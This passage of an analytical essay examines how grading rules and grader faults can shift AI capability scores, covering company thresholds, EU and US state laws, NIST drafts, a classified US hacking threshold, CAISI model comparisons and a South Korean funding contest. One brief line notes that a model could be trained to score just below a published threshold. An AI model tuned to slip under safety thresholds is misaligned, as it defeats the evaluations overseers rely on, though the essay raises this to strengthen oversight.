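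Saturation is the most convincing objection for the High threshold in biology. Astra scores so far above the virology cut-off that no plausible grading error could put it below. OpenAI thinks two of its four High tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. METR's hardest software tasks no longer set a useful limit either. Anthropic now decides about CB-2 largely by examining a model's remaining weaknesses.

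Once a threshold is saturated, attention usually moves to the next, which needs new tests and graders. AI self-improvement is the clearest current example. GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was above it, but GPT-6.2 Sol was not. Moderate grading errors are more likely to affect the result when a threshold separates models released weeks apart or on the same day.

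### Has a grading rule ever decided the outcome?

No published decision about a capability threshold is known to have depended on a grading rule. The closest case is Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test, which was above or below the cut-off depending on how refusals were handled. But Astra was above two of the other three cut-offs under every rule, and OpenAI was already taking a precautionary approach. CORE-Bench's 80% trigger did depend on corrected grades, but it was unrelated to safeguards.

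SEC-bench Pro, a test related to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, measures how well models find software flaws. OpenAI found that the test's public grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited the accuracy of the scores. OpenAI added an AI agent to examine each solution more closely. The decision about Astra also drew on other tests and on the experts' trials, so there is no sign that this correction changed it.

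The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders would need the model's responses and the details of the grader to check whether another rule would have changed a decision. Companies have good reason to withhold answers to questions about dangerous biology, but they could publish the scores under two reasonable grading rules, as OpenAI already does for refusals.

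## Scores in regulation and government testing

Companies choose most of the thresholds they apply to their own models, as well as the tests and graders used, and lawmakers have mostly let them. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois set no passing score on any test. They apply to models or companies mainly on the basis of computing power and revenue, which can be measured without a grader. The closest thing to an official cut-off is a classified American threshold for hacking ability.

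### Computing power first in the European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article requires these capabilities to be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but specifies no benchmark or score. Instead, it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

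The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, computing power, number of users, and results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations. Above the threshold, a company can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A grader that marks correct answers wrong would help the company in both cases, because a low score makes it harder to justify designation and easier to justify an exemption.

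The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so grading faults are most likely to put it in the wrong class when they affect some models more than others.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires more of their tests than the Act does. Signatories normally have to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment. Their evaluations must be rigorous enough that the results reflect the model and not flaws in the method. Signatories must also report to the AI Office what tests they ran, how they scored them, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist.

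The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check its grader. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the grader marks 10% of those correct answers wrong, so it misgrades 8% of all responses. The chance that five random responses include at least one of these errors is 34%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, which would be much more useful for estimating how often the grader makes this error.

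### How a company's grader gains legal weight

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the tests, the cut-offs and the graders. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026.

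These duties give graders legal weight. Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores 75% or higher on a certain test, and a faulty grader gives a new model 72% instead of its true 80%, as in the earlier example. The company releases the model without the safeguards and reports that it is below the threshold. The grader has then determined whether the promised safeguards apply and whether the company's public statement is accurate, even though no law mentions the grader.

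California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. As I read it, a score that was wrong because of an undiscovered grading fault would probably be exempt. A company would have a much weaker defense if its staff had found the fault and left the score uncorrected.

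A broken promise is also easier to prove if it set a precise cut-off than if it relied on expert judgment. These laws could therefore discourage numerical thresholds, although Anthropic had other reasons for moving away from them.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its framework could approve the 72% score in the example, because the company used the score as it had promised. To find the fault, the auditor would need the model's stored responses. The auditor could rescore them under a second reasonable rule, then have experts read a sample of the rejected ones.

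Two other checks would need only the company's records and no knowledge of virology. The auditor could find out whether the same judge model had graded both the new AI model and the human experts whose scores set the threshold, and whether the company had changed its treatment of refusals since choosing that threshold. The depth of the audits will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and on whether they treat the grader as part of the framework.

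### Voluntary rules for testing and reporting

California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun writing such standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: choosing goals and benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analyzing and reporting the results.

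The draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is entirely voluntary. CAISI took comments on it until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on how reliable AI agents are. NIST's list of CAISI updates showed no final version by early December, but it did show a companion document, AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyze results.

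In November, the center also released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extent to which an AI system improves what people can do. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is closer than a score on written questions to what many safety thresholds describe, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but measuring it still requires someone to decide whether each participant succeeded.

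NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, although deciding what a score means causes most of the difficulty with capability thresholds.

The most specific guidance on reporting dangerous-capability tests comes from outside government. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, with 28 criteria in six categories. One category covers how a test is built and graded. Under it, a company should report the number of questions, the answer format, and how the test's makers wrote and checked the reference answers. If a model grades the responses, the company should name it, describe how it works, and say whether anyone has compared its grades with those of people or another grader.

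OpenAI would fall short on the last points for the free-answer version of ProtocolQA because its description of the test omits the grading method, the kind of gap the standard is meant to expose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used STREAM as a checklist for three companies' reports, all published before the standard existed, so omissions in them were not broken commitments. A report could also meet every grading criterion and still describe a bad grader. For example, disclosing a grader's 15% miss rate lets readers correct the score, but the reported score is still wrong.

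### A classified threshold

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes test results the basis for an official category. It directs federal agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the consequences of that label. Participation is voluntary, but the government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centers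 with security clearance act as independent assessors.

The administration finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question.

A reasonable argument for keeping the threshold secret is that a developer could train a model to score just below a published one. The Federation's proposal would preserve the advantage of secrecy while letting someone else examine the grader. Grading hacking tests usually takes less interpretation than grading written answers, since a program can often check whether an attack worked. But the problems with SEC-bench Pro's public grader show that these tests need checking too.

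### Comparing American and Chinese models

CAISI gives more detail about grading in its public comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, against American models and found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The table compares GLM-5.2 with the highest-scoring American model on each test.

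| Test | What earns credit | GLM-5.2 (%) | Best US model (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Each of 16 signs of progress toward exploiting a software flaw | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Completing a hacking challenge | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| PortBench | Hidden tests passed by a program rewritten in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing a project's own tests | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
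| FrontierScience | A judge model's approval of a short answer | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Choosing the correct option | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Correct answer, always a whole number | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Correct answer | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Correct answer | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |

A grading fault could not plausibly explain the three largest gaps. If GLM-5.2 truly equaled the best model on the hacking challenges, the grader must have missed 44% of GLM-5.2's successes and none of the best model's. On ExploitBench, it must have missed 63%. Graders did miss that many in the earlier cases where extractors couldn't read a model's final answer, but these tests check what a program does instead of searching prose.

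The results on written answers are much less secure. The gap on FrontierScience is only about twice its standard error, and CAISI doesn't name the judge model. On Omni-MATH-2, changing the judge moved scores unevenly, by up to 6.5 points. A shift that large and uneven could remove most of the gap on FrontierScience and reorder the models on GPQA-Diamond and all three mathematics tests.

The mathematics scores also depended on whether the prompt asked for a particular format. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an "exact answer" and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. That drop would have moved GLM-5.2 from second place to last among five models on SMT, and from third place to last on OTIS-AIME. CAISI doesn't say whether the prompt made the answers easier to find or made the model more accurate.

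The other models may not have been tested with their developers' own prompts. Rounded to whole numbers, the mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so CAISI probably reused them. Using the developer's own prompt is a sensible way to show what a model can do, but a fair ranking would give every developer the chance to supply one.

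This matters most for CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). In a simple average over hacking, software, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro, its closest rival in the table of scores, by a little over 2 points. Without Z.ai's prompt, that lead would shrink to 1 point or disappear. CAISI's own ranking uses more tests and a different calculation, but a lead this narrow justifies the word "probably".

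### From scores to months

CAISI combines the tests with item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A model with ability *θ* succeeds on a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI rates models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to that model, 999 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's rating was close to GPT-5's, so CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American models.

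The published scores give a rough idea of how far a grading fault could move that figure. With CAISI's equal weighting of five domains, DeepSeek averaged 63%, Opus 4.6 71% and GPT-5.5 83%, so each point of average score corresponds to 20 to 26 rating points. A fault that lowered only DeepSeek's mathematics score, by 10 points, would lower its average by 2 points and its rating by about 50. American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 50 points is about a month and a half of progress.

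A 20-point fault across a whole domain, again affecting only one model, would change the estimated lag by about three months. The lag might then be five or eleven months instead of eight, but DeepSeek would still be behind. Closing the whole gap with GPT-5.5 would take a 20-point fault in every domain. The conclusion that DeepSeek trails the leading American models is therefore much safer than the estimate that it trails them by eight months.

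The choice of tests had a larger effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, its model looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which protects against choosing tests that favor a conclusion but not against grading errors.

CAISI took some precautions against technical faults. It reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond for both Chinese models, and on another mathematics test for GLM-5.2. This check would catch a badly broken answer extractor on those tests, but not on the others. CAISI also ran the American models without the outer safeguards that block some requests, because refusals would lower their scores.

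The evaluation reports do not always describe scoring precisely. The report on GLM-5.2 defines the SWE-bench Verified score as the share of test cases passed, while the May evaluation describes it in terms of tasks solved. The second description is probably accurate, because the stated standard error of 2.0 points is what all-or-nothing marking of 489 problems would produce.

### A check with other tests and rules

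UK AISI's assessment supports the conclusion on hacking. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind. CAISI had also matched its hacking ability to Opus 4.6. The two institutes used partly different tests, so their agreement is better evidence than a second run of the same test. However, both use the Inspect harness, so its faults could affect both results.

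The two institutes also jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which can be scored by the average number of steps reached or by the number of complete attacks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, so it got about 60% as far. If only complete attacks count, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models succeeded in six and seven.

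ExploitBench has a similar pattern. Kimi K3 scored 32% with credit for partial progress, but never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Counting only that result makes the gap look much wider, though the American models lead under both rules. The stricter rule is more relevant to a government worried about complete attacks, but partial credit gives earlier warning that a model is getting close to carrying one out.

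The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. Neither document explains the difference of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the first report's standard error of 0.9 points but much smaller than a gap of 36 points.

### An index in a South Korean funding contest

Scores can also influence who receives government support. South Korea runs a publicly funded program to develop its own AI foundation models, and eliminates teams in stages. In the second stage, Motif Technologies had the highest score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, but did worse in expert and user assessments and was eliminated. The contest was about public funding, not model safety.

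The result started an argument in South Korea over whether developers were tuning models to benchmarks and how well benchmark scores reflect practical use. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index, raising the share of private tests from 20% to 40%. In *AAII Overhaul Unrelated to Motif's Elimination*, an interview for ZDNet Korea (Jang, 2026), the company's co-founder George Cameron denied that the revision was a response to any particular event and said the company had been increasing the share of private tests for some time.

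The revision can't have caused the elimination, because it came afterward. Nothing in the interview contradicts Cameron's denial, but the denial rests on Cameron's word. Jang doesn't report how much weight the index carried in the government's decision, but the team with the best index score lost once the government added other kinds of evidence.

The same revision changed the order of the leading American models. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra had 61 points and ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, under the new version, GPT-6 Astra ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis had changed which tests it counted and how it weighted them, so a government that writes such an index into its rules also has to specify the version.
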